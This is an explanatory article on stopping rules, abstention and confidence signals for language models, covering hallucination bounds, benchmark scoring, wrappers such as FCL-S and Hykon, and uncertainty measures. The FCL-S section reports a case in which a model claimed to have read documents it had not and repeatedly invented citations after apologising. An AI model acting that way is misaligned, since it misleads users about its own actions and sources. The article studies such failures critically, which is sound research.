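# Stopping rules and "unknown" as a final answer in language models

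## Why a model would be made to stop or say "unknown"

A stopping rule for a language model is a condition, fixed in advance, that when met ends the model's reasoning, its sampling of further answers or its revision of an answer. Some rules end in an answer, and others in abstention, where the system withholds any answer it had and returns "unknown" to the user or the next program in the chain. People write such rules mainly because language models produce hallucinations, which are false statements that look just like true ones. A rule has no access to the correct answer and must rely on a proxy for correctness, so it will catch some right answers along with wrong ones. An evaluation of a rule therefore needs to establish whether it removes errors or mostly removes useful answers.

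### How a model produces an answer it lacks

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, sometimes whole words and sometimes fragments: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

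$$P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Generation ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end, or when the text hits a length limit. No step in this process checks whether the model has the fact needed to answer the question. There is always a next token to pick, and "I don't know" is one of many possible strings, each with its own probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper. ChatGPT answered with a statistical bandwidth, Claude with a closed-end fund and DeepSeek with a group-buying scheme. All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

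Training does little to close this gap at first. Pretraining, the initial stage, fits the model to a huge body of text by having it predict the next token, and, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary, points out, none of that text carries a label of true or false. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it. Birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by way of an easier job. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half randomly chosen errors, and sort them, using only the probability that the model gives each statement. A model that sorts badly must also generate badly:

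$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ is the difference between the model and its training text in how much probability falls on high-probability responses. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small. For a birthday that the training text never mentions, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. The best way to sort them is to call every date false, which gets the true half of the pile wrong, so the bound is close to 100%. A related result uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, because Alan Turing showed that this share estimates how much is missing from the sample. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The analysis assumes that the training text has no errors, and the bound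 holds even if that text contains many examples of "I don't know".

The bounds apply to models straight out of pretraining, so they don't make false answers inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a trivial system that never hallucinates. It avoids errors by following a rule about when to answer. It responds only when its table of questions and answers or its calculator covers the question, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

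Many recent models use the same token-by-token loop to write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the final answer. The trace can help a great deal when the answer can be worked out in steps. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out one letter at a time, which gets around the problem of tokens like EEP. There are no such steps for finding a stranger's birthday, but nothing in the loop prevents the model from writing a long trace and then a date.

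### What exactly stops

Stopping involves at least three decisions that can be made independently, though people tend to speak of it as one. Suppose a user wants to know what year a minor politician took office. The software may end the reasoning after a set number of tokens, or once the reasoning consistently points to 1931. This limits the amount of work but doesn't determine the final answer. A second pass may then produce 1934, and the system needs a rule for whether to keep the first answer. Finally, the system returns either a year or "unknown".

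A system can stop reasoning early or reason to its limit, and in either case it can answer or abstain. Stopping early can miss an answer that more reasoning would have reached. Freezing an answer keeps it from changing, which protects a right answer but also preserves a wrong one. Abstaining discards the answer whether it was right or wrong. Where "unknown" is a terminal state, the system produces nothing more on the question unless a stated condition reopens it, such as a new document from the user.

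Answering "unknown" is different from refusing for policy reasons. A model that declines to explain how to plan an attack may have the information, but its developer has decided that it should not share it. A model that answers "unknown" about the politician is allowed to give the year and withholds it because the system rates the answer too likely to be wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports the two separately, with scores for categories such as hate and attack planning in one place and factual accuracy and hallucination in another. Anyone who tests an abstention rule should do the same, because otherwise a stricter content policy will look like a more cautious rule.

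"Unknown" is sometimes the correct answer to a question. Kalai and colleagues mention a bias benchmark that describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and then asks who likely planted the bomb. The story doesn't give enough information to tell, so the benchmark lists "I don't know" as the correct answer.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, and to some extent it does. The central argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is that the usual tests favor guessing instead. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never has a lower average score than leaving a blank. The formal result is slightly stronger. If at least one of a finite list of candidate answers earns the point,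 then some candidate must have a *p* above zero, and the best guess scores higher on average than a blank.

Even random guesses can raise a model's score. A model that picks a random date for each of 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know would average about 3 points and about 997 false statements, and it would rank above a model that left all 1,000 blank.

Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks in the 2025 paper's survey give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. This scoring conflicts with OpenAI's published guidance for its models, which ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.

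The proof shows what a system that maximizes its score should do. For the separate claim that leaderboards have in fact pushed models toward guessing, the paper gives a plausible account of how developers choose between models but doesn't measure the effect. Still, it would be surprising if the incentive had no effect, since so much of model development consists of trying to raise these scores.

### Errors removed and answers lost

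OpenAI illustrates the point by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* states that the aim is to answer as many questions as possible while getting few wrong, with "not attempted" as a separate category. The models are o4-mini, an older reasoning model, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the *GPT-5 System Card*'s name for the small version of the GPT-5 reasoning model.

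Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective error is the share of answered questions that it gets wrong, and selective accuracy is one minus selective error. The small GPT-5 model was right on 22% of all questions and wrong on 26%, so its coverage was 48% and its selective error was 26/48, or 54%. For o4-mini, coverage was 99% and selective error was 75/99, or 76%. The last two rows of the table come from a later run, discussed below.

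| Model and source | Right | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini, default (Kalai and colleagues) | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess (Kalai and colleagues) | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 77.9% |

On accuracy alone o4-mini wins by two points. Set against that, the newer model made 49 points fewer errors. Two right answers given up for 49 wrong ones avoided looks like a splendid trade, and it would be a bad one only if a right answer were worth more than about 24 avoided errors. (The newer model was still wrong on more than half of what it did answer, so nobody should mistake it for a reliable source on these questions.)

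However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an abstention rule, because the two models also differ in their training and in the facts they learned. If the newer model learned slightly more, the comparison will understate how many right answers that model loses by abstaining.

Comparing GPT-5-mini with o4-mini seems to have understated how many right answers are lost by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues later tested GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction to make its best guess. It abstained more by default than in the earlier results, but the comparison within this run is what matters. When told to guess, the model attempted another 61.7% of the questions, which raised its right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. It also did slightly better than o4-mini given the same instruction, 21.8% to 20.2%. Abstaining therefore lost GPT-5-mini nearly six points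 of right answers, rather than the two suggested by the comparison between models. That lowers the number of errors avoided per right answer lost from about 24 to just under ten, which is still worthwhile for most purposes.

Those 5.8 points are an estimate of over-abstention, or abstaining on questions the system would have answered correctly. Roughly one in eleven of the withheld answers would have been right. The estimate is net, since the instruction may also have caused the model to give wrong answers to a few questions it gets right by default.

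Selective error alone is a poor way to judge a rule because a system can lower it by over-abstaining, answering only the easiest questions. According to IBM Think, Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, said that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a rule for abstaining on SimpleQA, using four models then at the frontier. The model generates two answers independently and then judges whether they agree. If they do, the system delivers the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The paper reports accuracy and a score equal to right answers minus wrong ones, so the change in wrong answers can be calculated from the two. Right answers fell by about 3 points and wrong answers by 10 for Claude Opus 4.5, by 7 and 30 for GPT-5, by 10 and 19 for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 13 and 32 for Grok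 4. Wrong answers fell more than right answers for every model, but the ratio varied by model from about two to one to more than four to one. Because accuracy fell for all four, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the rule for every model.

The same experiment also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decide whether to answer. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When a wrong answer lost three or nine times what a right one earned, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, worse than if they had answered nothing. Reasoning doesn't reliably solve this either. In OpenAI's early SimpleQA tests, o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than models that reasoned less, and OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model recognize what it doesn't know. But o4-mini, which also reasons before answering,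 abstained on 1% of questions.

### The reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer predates language models by decades. It comes from work on character recognition, where a machine that can't tell one letter from another may do better to set the character aside than to pick one. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated recognition as a decision problem in which rejection is one of the available actions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other under the best possible rule, meaning the one that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. This rule rejects an input if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. A rejected character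 could then go to another system or to a human supervisor, which people now call a fallback.

The guarantee holds only if Chow's rule has good estimates of the probability of each class, according to the lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*. A character reader can at least attempt these estimates because it chooses from a short fixed list. A language model gives a probability to every string it might write, but the probability of one true answer can be split among many wordings, and a fluent falsehood can receive a high probability. Whoever designs a stopping rule for a language model therefore has to find a way to estimate the probability that Chow's rule takes as input.

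## Proposed rules: states, checks and who controls them

Even with a good estimate of the probability that an answer is right, stopping a model requires some part of the system to compare the estimate with a cutoff and control what happens next, including when the user objects. Several recent proposals add rules that govern the model while it runs, leaving its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. A few of these proposals include experiments, while others are specifications without results.

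### FCL-S and the false-correction loop

Hiroko Konishi's FCL-S kernel, a self-deposited specification, gives "unknown" an unusually elaborate role. The kernel is a wrapper, a program that sits between the user and the model and controls which outputs get through. FCL-S stands for False-Correction Loop Stabilizer, after a pattern that *Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. That preprint is a case study of one long dialogue with a commercial model referred to as "Model Z". The model claimed to have read scientific documents it hadn't, and invented page numbers, sections and document identifiers for them. It then repeatedly apologized, claimed to have read the document and produced new fabrications.

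This loop could continue indefinitely, since every correction from the user also works as a request for another answer. But one dialogue can only show that the loop occurs, not how often or in which models. The preprint also attributes the loop to rewards that favor coherence and engagement over accuracy, which a study of outputs alone can't establish. The model may just have been continuing a conversation in which an apology and a new citation had followed every objection.

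Konishi's remedy is a terminal state called the Unknown Stable Terminal. It returns a structured list of what is missing and safe next steps for verification, which is more useful than a bare "unknown". If the user asks what year the minor politician first took office, the missing item might be a dated record of the appointment, and the next step might be a visit to the county archive.

A component called the Stop/Correction Boundary controls entry to that state. It runs one check before the model generates an answer and one after, and failing either leads to "unknown". The first check can stop a question that lacks essential material, so the model doesn't write an answer that would be discarded. The second can catch an unsupported claim or a contradiction in the generated text.

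The third component, Attribution Fixation, keeps an author's own definitions separate from outside observations and inferences. Konishi wants to prevent the system from drifting toward what a more authoritative source would probably say. This makes sense when the question is what an author meant by a term, but it is riskier when the question is whether the author is right, because the system would keep a mistaken definition as firmly as a correct one.

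Two numbers turn these ideas into checks. The first is a cutoff of −2.5 on the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, which the kernel uses to detect a mismatch in confidence. Assuming natural logarithms, −2.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 8%. That is a very low bar, and averaging makes it lower still. Take an answer of ten tokens, nine of them routine words with probability 0.9 and one of them the year, with probability 0.05:

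$$\frac{9 \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.05}{10} \approx -0.39$$

The model gave this year a one-in-twenty chance, yet the answer passes easily. For the average to reach −2.5, the probability of the year would have to fall to about one in 28 billion. (How well token probabilities predict errors in general is a separate matter, but this particular cutoff looks likely to miss a wrong date inside a fluent sentence.)

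The other number is 0.35, a limit on a "drift score" that measures how far the text has moved from the author's definitions. The limit's meaning depends on how the score is calculated. In notes for a later version, Konishi proposes using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This change could shift every score while the limit stayed at 0.35. The same notes describe a strict mode that would adjust how strongly the rules apply. The present kernel also tracks unresolved "unknowns" to reduce false alarms about contradictions.

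Konishi calls the −2.5 cutoff a heuristic. The deposit's summary includes a test plan, with metrics for ungrounded claims, drift, failures in long conversations and errors that accumulate across an agent's steps, but no results. There is therefore no measurement of how many errors FCL-S removes or how many right answers it blocks.

### Hykon: gradual responses without a correctness score

Hykon v4.1, by Kon Lionis, is another layer that acts on the conversation without changing the model's weights. It can respond to risk by limiting the scope of its answer, stating its uncertainty or halting. These options could preserve some useful answers that a strict choice between answering and "unknown" would lose, such as "the early 1930s" when the user doesn't need an exact year.

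Lionis calls the score that controls these responses a measure of stability and says it doesn't estimate correctness. But Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right, and a conversation can be perfectly stable while the model repeats the same wrong year. Someone could still test whether low stability goes along with errors, but the scoring rubrics, prompt templates and experimental logs were only planned when Lionis released v4.1.

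A related specification, *Hykon S-OS* (2026), allows escalation in one direction only, toward stabilization or termination. Engineers call this design fail-closed because the system stops when something goes wrong. This is sensible where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. But the system cannot recover from a false stop (halting on a question that the rule should have let through) unless the designer adds a way to do so. Like FCL-S, *Hykon S-OS* presents no results.

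### Separating the signal from the policy

Wei Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, makes a simpler proposal and tests it. A system should compute its signals in one place and choose its action in another. The signal might be a probability that the available information is sufficient, and the policy is a fixed function from signals to actions, so the same signals always lead to the same action. One option is to choose the action *a* with the highest utility given the context *c*:

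$$U(a,c) = R(a,c) - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k(a,c)$$

R is the reward, each C is a drawback such as delay or expense, and each λ sets how much that drawback matters. An epistemic control layer is a wrapper that uses this kind of calculation to choose between answering, asking, gathering information and deferring. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −3 and "unknown" is worth 0. With a 60% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. If asking the user subtracts 0.2 but would raise the chance to 90%, asking first is worth 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the system should ask. Estimating the 60% and the 90% is harder than doing the calculation.

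Sun ran three experiments, mostly on Granite 4 micro, a small IBM model. In one, the system had to create a calendar event from a request that might lack a date, a time, a duration or attendees. A model call marked which fields the user had supplied. Code then applied three rules in order: if the last attempt failed, ask the user; if all four fields are there, create the event; otherwise, ask for whatever is missing. This succeeded in every scenario, each run ten times. When Sun instead prompted the model to choose the next step, success fell to 75% with two fields missing, 60% with three and 10% with all four.

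The separation also made a failure easy to find. On Llama 3 8B, the rule-based system succeeded only 75% of the time when one field was missing. In the logs, the signal correctly marked the duration as missing and the policy correctly called for a question, but the model then wrote one about the date and time. Sun changed only the instruction for writing questions, and success rose to 100%.

A second experiment compared code with a policy written into the prompt on the task of finding one person among 200 from a partial description. The written policy helped when the right action followed from the number of remaining candidates, raising success from 85% to 95% in one scenario. In the hardest scenario, the model succeeded 35% of the time with or without the policy, while the code succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored the code, which kept an updated list of candidates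 that the model never received. The prompt also left out the cutoffs that the code used, advising only that asking is usually safer when there are many candidates. The result shows that a policy needs access to the current state, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model with that access could follow the policy.

The third experiment comes closest to a stopping rule. After retrieving some passages for a question, the system had to decide whether to stop or search again, up to twice. On questions where the answer turned up only after more searching, the prompt succeeded 14% of the time and the explicit rule 88%, according to Sun's results table (the paper's text gives 12% and 86%). In 64% of the prompt's failures on these questions, the model wrote that the answer was absent from the passages and then chose to stop anyway. These failures are the best evidence in the paper for separating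 assessment from the choice of action, because the model chose the wrong action after assessing the passages correctly.

The size of the gain should be interpreted with caution, because success meant that the answer appeared somewhere in the passages when the system stopped. Always searching twice would therefore have scored 100% on these questions by construction. The explicit rule's advantage over that strategy was that it used fewer searches, averaging 1.34. On easy questions, which needed no further search, it averaged 0.62 searches, compared with 0.10 for the prompt. None of the systems could return "unknown" when the searches ran out, so the experiment supports explicit control over when to stop but doesn't show what abstention would gain or lose.

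### A state table and one question

A convenient way to write down such a policy is as a finite-state machine, a fixed list of states and the permitted moves between them. Finite-state machines long predate language models. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) mentions their use in dialogue systems and robot planning, and applies one to an assistant that checks relevance, estimates its confidence and retrieves documents before answering. A minimal version for the decisions here needs five states.

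| State | What the system does | Where it may go next |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Writes a candidate answer, up to a token limit | Checking |
| Checking | Compares the confidence signal with the cutoff | Answered, if the signal passes. Asking, if it fails, the user could supply a specific missing item and the limit on questions allows it. Otherwise unknown |
| Asking | Requests the missing item | Answering, if the reply supplies it. Otherwise unknown |
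| Answered | Returns the answer and stops | Answering, only on new evidence |
| Unknown | Returns "unknown", the missing items and next steps, and stops | Answering, only on new evidence |

The rules don't allow a system to go straight from checking back to answering. Sun's calendar system has the same restriction, which prevents it from retrying blindly after a failure. The rules also limit the number of questions, because otherwise a system could alternate between answering and asking forever. *CLARITY* (2025), a clinical triage assistant, formally specifies a maximum number of attempts for its internal cycle.

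Suppose the system checks whether two independently generated answers agree, and it may ask the user only one question. A user asks when a minor politician took office. The model answers 1931 on the first run and 1934 on the second, so the check fails. The politician held two offices, so the system asks which one the user means, and the user answers county treasurer. The two new answers are 1934 and 1938. The check has failed again and the system has used its only question, so it returns "unknown" with a note that it needs a dated record of the appointment.

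The user then writes, "Are you sure? I thought it was 1931." Without the rules, the model would apologize and give another year, starting the false-correction loop. Under the table's rules, the state stays the same because an objection without a source isn't new evidence. Later the user pastes in a county record of the swearing-in, dated January 1935, which does reopen the question. The model answers twice from the record, gets 1935 both times, and the system moves to "answered".

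Calling a state terminal leaves several details unspecified, including how long it lasts. If "unknown" holds only for the current turn, the user can get around it by asking again. If 5% of attempts produce a wrong answer that passes the check, and the attempts are independent, then ten attempts have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one such answer. Making the state last for the whole session prevents this, as long as the system recognizes reworded versions of the same question. The program must also store the state outside the model's text, where the model can't overlook it.

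The rules also need to define new evidence. A document that supplies an item listed as missing clearly counts, and so does a search result that wasn't available before. Repetition, insistence and further text from the model itself shouldn't count. A user's bare claim is harder to classify, because the user may well know the answer. The system could record "the user says 1931" without presenting 1931 as verified, which seems a good use of Konishi's idea of fixing attributions.

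Existing agent systems draw these lines in different places:

- *Soteria* (2026) has an outside program that silently drops any tool call that the model makes after reaching the accepting state, so the end state holds even if the model tries to continue.
- *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, treats an exception as a recoverable pause and returns to its analysis when an engineer replies to a question.
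- *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) uses nine states for a medical consultation, including "completed" and "aborted", and rejects illegal moves outright. It also states a property that anyone can check against a log: every prescription must eventually lead to a review or an abort.

Some researchers reject "unknown" as a final answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) treats "I don't know" as a signal to ask the model again or pass the question to another model. In the paper, models trained with moderate penalties for wrong answers abstain on 15% to 30% of problems and get 95% to 99% of the rest right. Since outputs vary from run to run, a model that abstains once may solve the problem on a later attempt.

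The arithmetic behind the 40% above also applies to right answers. More attempts let through more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how many of the answers that eventually pass are correct. A designer can accommodate the objection by allowing a fixed number of attempts before "unknown" becomes terminal, since unlimited attempts would defeat the purpose of the check.

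### Where the rule lives

The same rule can be placed in a prompt, a wrapper, the model's trained behavior or the serving system, which is the software that runs the model and picks its tokens. The location determines who can see the rule and who can get around it.

| Place | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anyone with the prompt's text | Whoever writes the prompt | The model may fail to follow it, or follow conflicting text instead |
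| Wrapper | Anyone with the code and logs | The application's developer | The developer, or a caller who reaches the model directly |
| Trained behavior | People with the weights, and only in part | Whoever can train the model further | A prompt may shift it, and a wrapper can withhold the answer |
| Serving system | The company or person running it | The same operator | The operator, or a user with access to the relevant setting |

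A prompt is the easiest rule to write. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses this one: "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'". Anyone can read this instruction, but it doesn't specify how uncertain the model must be before it gives that answer. The model has to set the cutoff during generation, and the cutoff may vary from one question to the next.

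Trained behavior is even harder to inspect. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) identifies a small set of components inside language models that causally influence whether a model answers or abstains. In one example, signals for abstention appear in the later layers but are too weak to reverse an earlier commitment to answering. The paper therefore describes hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. If so, an outside rule could use those signals, but finding the components requires access to the model's internals, which most people who use commercial models don't have.

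A serving system can cut off reasoning at a token limit and read token probabilities directly. A wrapper gets those probabilities only if the serving system passes them on, and FCL-S's cutoff of −2.5 depends on them. A wrapper that sees only text can compare several answers instead.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one of these and compared it with a prompt, using three older OpenAI models. The wrapper scores each answer on three things from 0 to 1: agreement among three generated answers (A), stability when the question is reworded (P), and the share of its content words that appear in the supplied context (C). It blocks the answer if the "support deficit" is too high:

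$$S = 1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3} > 0.55$$

The test had 50 items. Ten were answerable, and the model should have abstained on the other 40 because the context was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or because the user demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. "Wrong to answer" below is the share of all 50 items on which the model answered when it should have abstained.

| Model | No rule: wrong to answer | Prompt: wrong to answer | Wrapper: wrong to answer |
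|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% |

The prompt removed more errors, but for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o it also blocked one of the ten answerable items. The wrapper blocked none of the ten. The wrapper's main weakness was contradictory sources, where it let through 70% of the answers from the two newer models. A model that consistently answers from one source scores high on agreement, stability and overlap with the context.

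Combining the two rules gave 96% to 98% accuracy, counting a correct abstention as accurate, but the two newer models still abstained on the one answerable question they had lost with the prompt. There were only ten answerable questions, so that one abstention raised the over-abstention rate from 0% to 10%, and the experiment gives little evidence of how many useful answers either rule would block in practice. Accuracy was also high partly because most of the questions called for abstention. A system that abstained on every question would have scored 80%, the same as the wrapper with GPT-4o-mini.

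Hintsanen also ran 100 questions with no context and counted every answer as an error. With the prompt, the two newer models abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The wrapper blocked 98 to 100 with every model, so a wrapper can enforce abstention where a model doesn't follow instructions well. Some of the blocked answers may have been correct, though, since the models may have known them from training.

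### Are hand-set thresholds arbitrary?

Nearly all of these designs contain numbers that someone simply chose. FCL-S uses −2.5 and 0.35, and Hintsanen's wrapper uses 0.55. The medical system in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* requires a symptom completeness of 0.6 before it can diagnose and a diagnostic confidence of 0.7 before it can plan treatment. It's fair to object that such precise-looking numbers can make guesses seem like the result of careful engineering.

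The objection applies to some numbers more than others. Sun set a cutoff of 0.4 by hand in the search for one person among 200. The signal was one divided by the number of remaining candidates, so the cutoff means "act when two or fewer are left". Any cutoff above a third and up to a half would have the same effect. A reader can judge whether this rule is reasonable without running an experiment.

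This isn't possible for Hintsanen's cutoff of 0.55. On the contradictory items that passed, the three signals were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. An answer with those values would have a deficit of about 0.54 and would only just pass. A cutoff of 0.5 would block it, but might also block right answers whose wording overlaps little with the context. Choosing between the two cutoffs requires knowing how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed.

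A prompt that tells the model to abstain when "uncertain" still has a threshold, but nobody can see its value or adjust it slightly and count what changes. The strongest argument for explicit rules is that a developer can run the same questions through FCL-S at −2.5, −1 and −0.5 and count the errors and right answers that each cutoff blocks. Until someone does, there is no good reason to prefer −2.5 to the others.

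## Signals that can trigger a stop

A confidence signal is anything computed during or after generation that a system uses to predict whether an answer is right. A cutoff can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the signal's value tends to differ between them. Five common kinds of signal come from the model that wrote the answer, and a sixth comes from an outside checker, such as a test suite.

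Researchers usually report how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that blocks half of the wrong answers also blocks about 36% of the right ones at an AUROC of 0.6, 23% at 0.7, 12% at 0.8 and 3.5% at 0.9. Many published results are around 0.7, so a rule built on one of these signals can easily block a lot of useful answers.

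AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so a signal can have a high AUROC even if the answers it scores at 95% are right only 60% of the time. AUROC also depends on the question set, since almost any signal will do well on a mixture of very easy and impossible questions.

### Token probability and entropy

The signals that need the least extra computation reuse the probabilities that the model already computes at each token. The sum of their logarithms scores the whole answer, but it penalizes long answers, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out.

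Averaging over the tokens reduces that bias. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the sum with the average on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. It measured each with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The sum scored 0.582 and the average 0.427. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so neither works as a probability of being right.

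Entropy uses the model's whole distribution over the next token, rather than just the probability of the token that the software picked:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. If each year were a single token and the model split its probability evenly between 1931 and 1934, the entropy would be ln 2, or about 0.69. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), entropy from a single answer had an AUROC of 0.70 on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

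The reliability of a stop signal depends on how a system combines the scores of individual tokens. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that take images as well as text, and found that the highest entropy of any token did better than the average. This fits the problem with FCL-S's averaged cutoff, where nine routine words hid an improbable year that a maximum would have exposed. However, a maximum would also rise sharply at a harmless choice between "took office" and "became treasurer", because token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both wording and facts.

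### Agreement among repeated answers

To get around the wording problem, a system can have the model answer several times and compare the meanings. For a year or a number, it can use the share of samples that give the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. Sentences are harder to compare, and Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for them in 2023. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes the method as using a second model to judge whether one statement follows from another, and putting two answers in the same cluster only if each follows from the other. The signal is the entropy across clusters.

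Suppose five samples about the minor politician are "1931", "In 1931", "He took office in 1931", "1934" and "1938". As strings, all five differ, and their entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61. Grouped by meaning, they form one cluster of three and two clusters of one:

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

If all five answers had meant 1931, the semantic entropy would be zero. The two-way test can be too strict. "March 1931" implies "1931", but "1931" doesn't imply "March 1931", so a correct answer with an extra detail forms its own cluster.

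Counting samples like this requires only text. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes the original version, which instead adds up the generation probabilities of the answers in each cluster and so also needs token probabilities. With either method, five samples take about five times as much generation as one, plus the comparisons.

Measures that compare several sampled answers take more computation, but they tend to separate correct from incorrect answers better. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested kernel language entropy, a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of strict clusters. With ten samples, it had the best AUROC for 11 of the 12 models, while the highest-token entropy scored 0.04 to 0.09 lower. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026)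 found that semantic entropy generally beat token-level measures for models that take audio, although less consistently on trustworthiness benchmarks.

Results also vary a lot by dataset. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on one dataset but 0.46, no better than chance, on another where most answers were wrong. Disagreement between answers doesn't always indicate an error. For example, five different answers to "Name a river in France" may all be right.

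### Asking the model

The simplest signal is a confidence percentage that the model writes next to its answer. Any wrapper can read it, and it adds only a few tokens. (Hedging phrases in the reasoning trace, such as "I'm not sure", are a cruder version.) But models tend to write the same high number for every answer. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 80.7% of the readable confidences were at the maximum whether or not the answer was right, and 9.6% of responses had no readable confidence. The average AUROC was 0.60.

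Gemma 3 4B gave top confidence 97.7% of the time but got only 57.2% of its answers right, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to fix this by training the model to state a confidence based on its agreement across ten samples. Nearly all of the training targets were high, so the best way to fit them was to write 95% for every question.

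Reasoning models seem to do better. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.71 for stated confidence on mathematics, rising to 0.81 with the largest number of samples. Agreement between samples, used alone, rose from 0.71 to 0.79. Combining the two signals gave 0.84 with the fewest samples and 0.88 with the most. Using both signals on a few samples therefore worked better than using either one on many, presumably because they miss different errors.

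Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues used this method, called P(True), in 2022. It needs token probabilities and one short extra call. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds up the probabilities of several variants of "True", including uppercase forms and forms with a leading space, because different models split text into different tokens.

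P(True) avoids the problem of a model that writes "100%" every time, since the underlying probability can still vary. It averaged 0.71 in the multimodal tests, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence. But in *The Origins of Stochasticity* it had an AUROC of 0.65 on the first dataset and only 0.37 on the second, where reversing the scores would have worked better. Its Brier score on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was 0.36 to 0.37 depending on the prompt, which is better than token probability but worse than a constant 50%.

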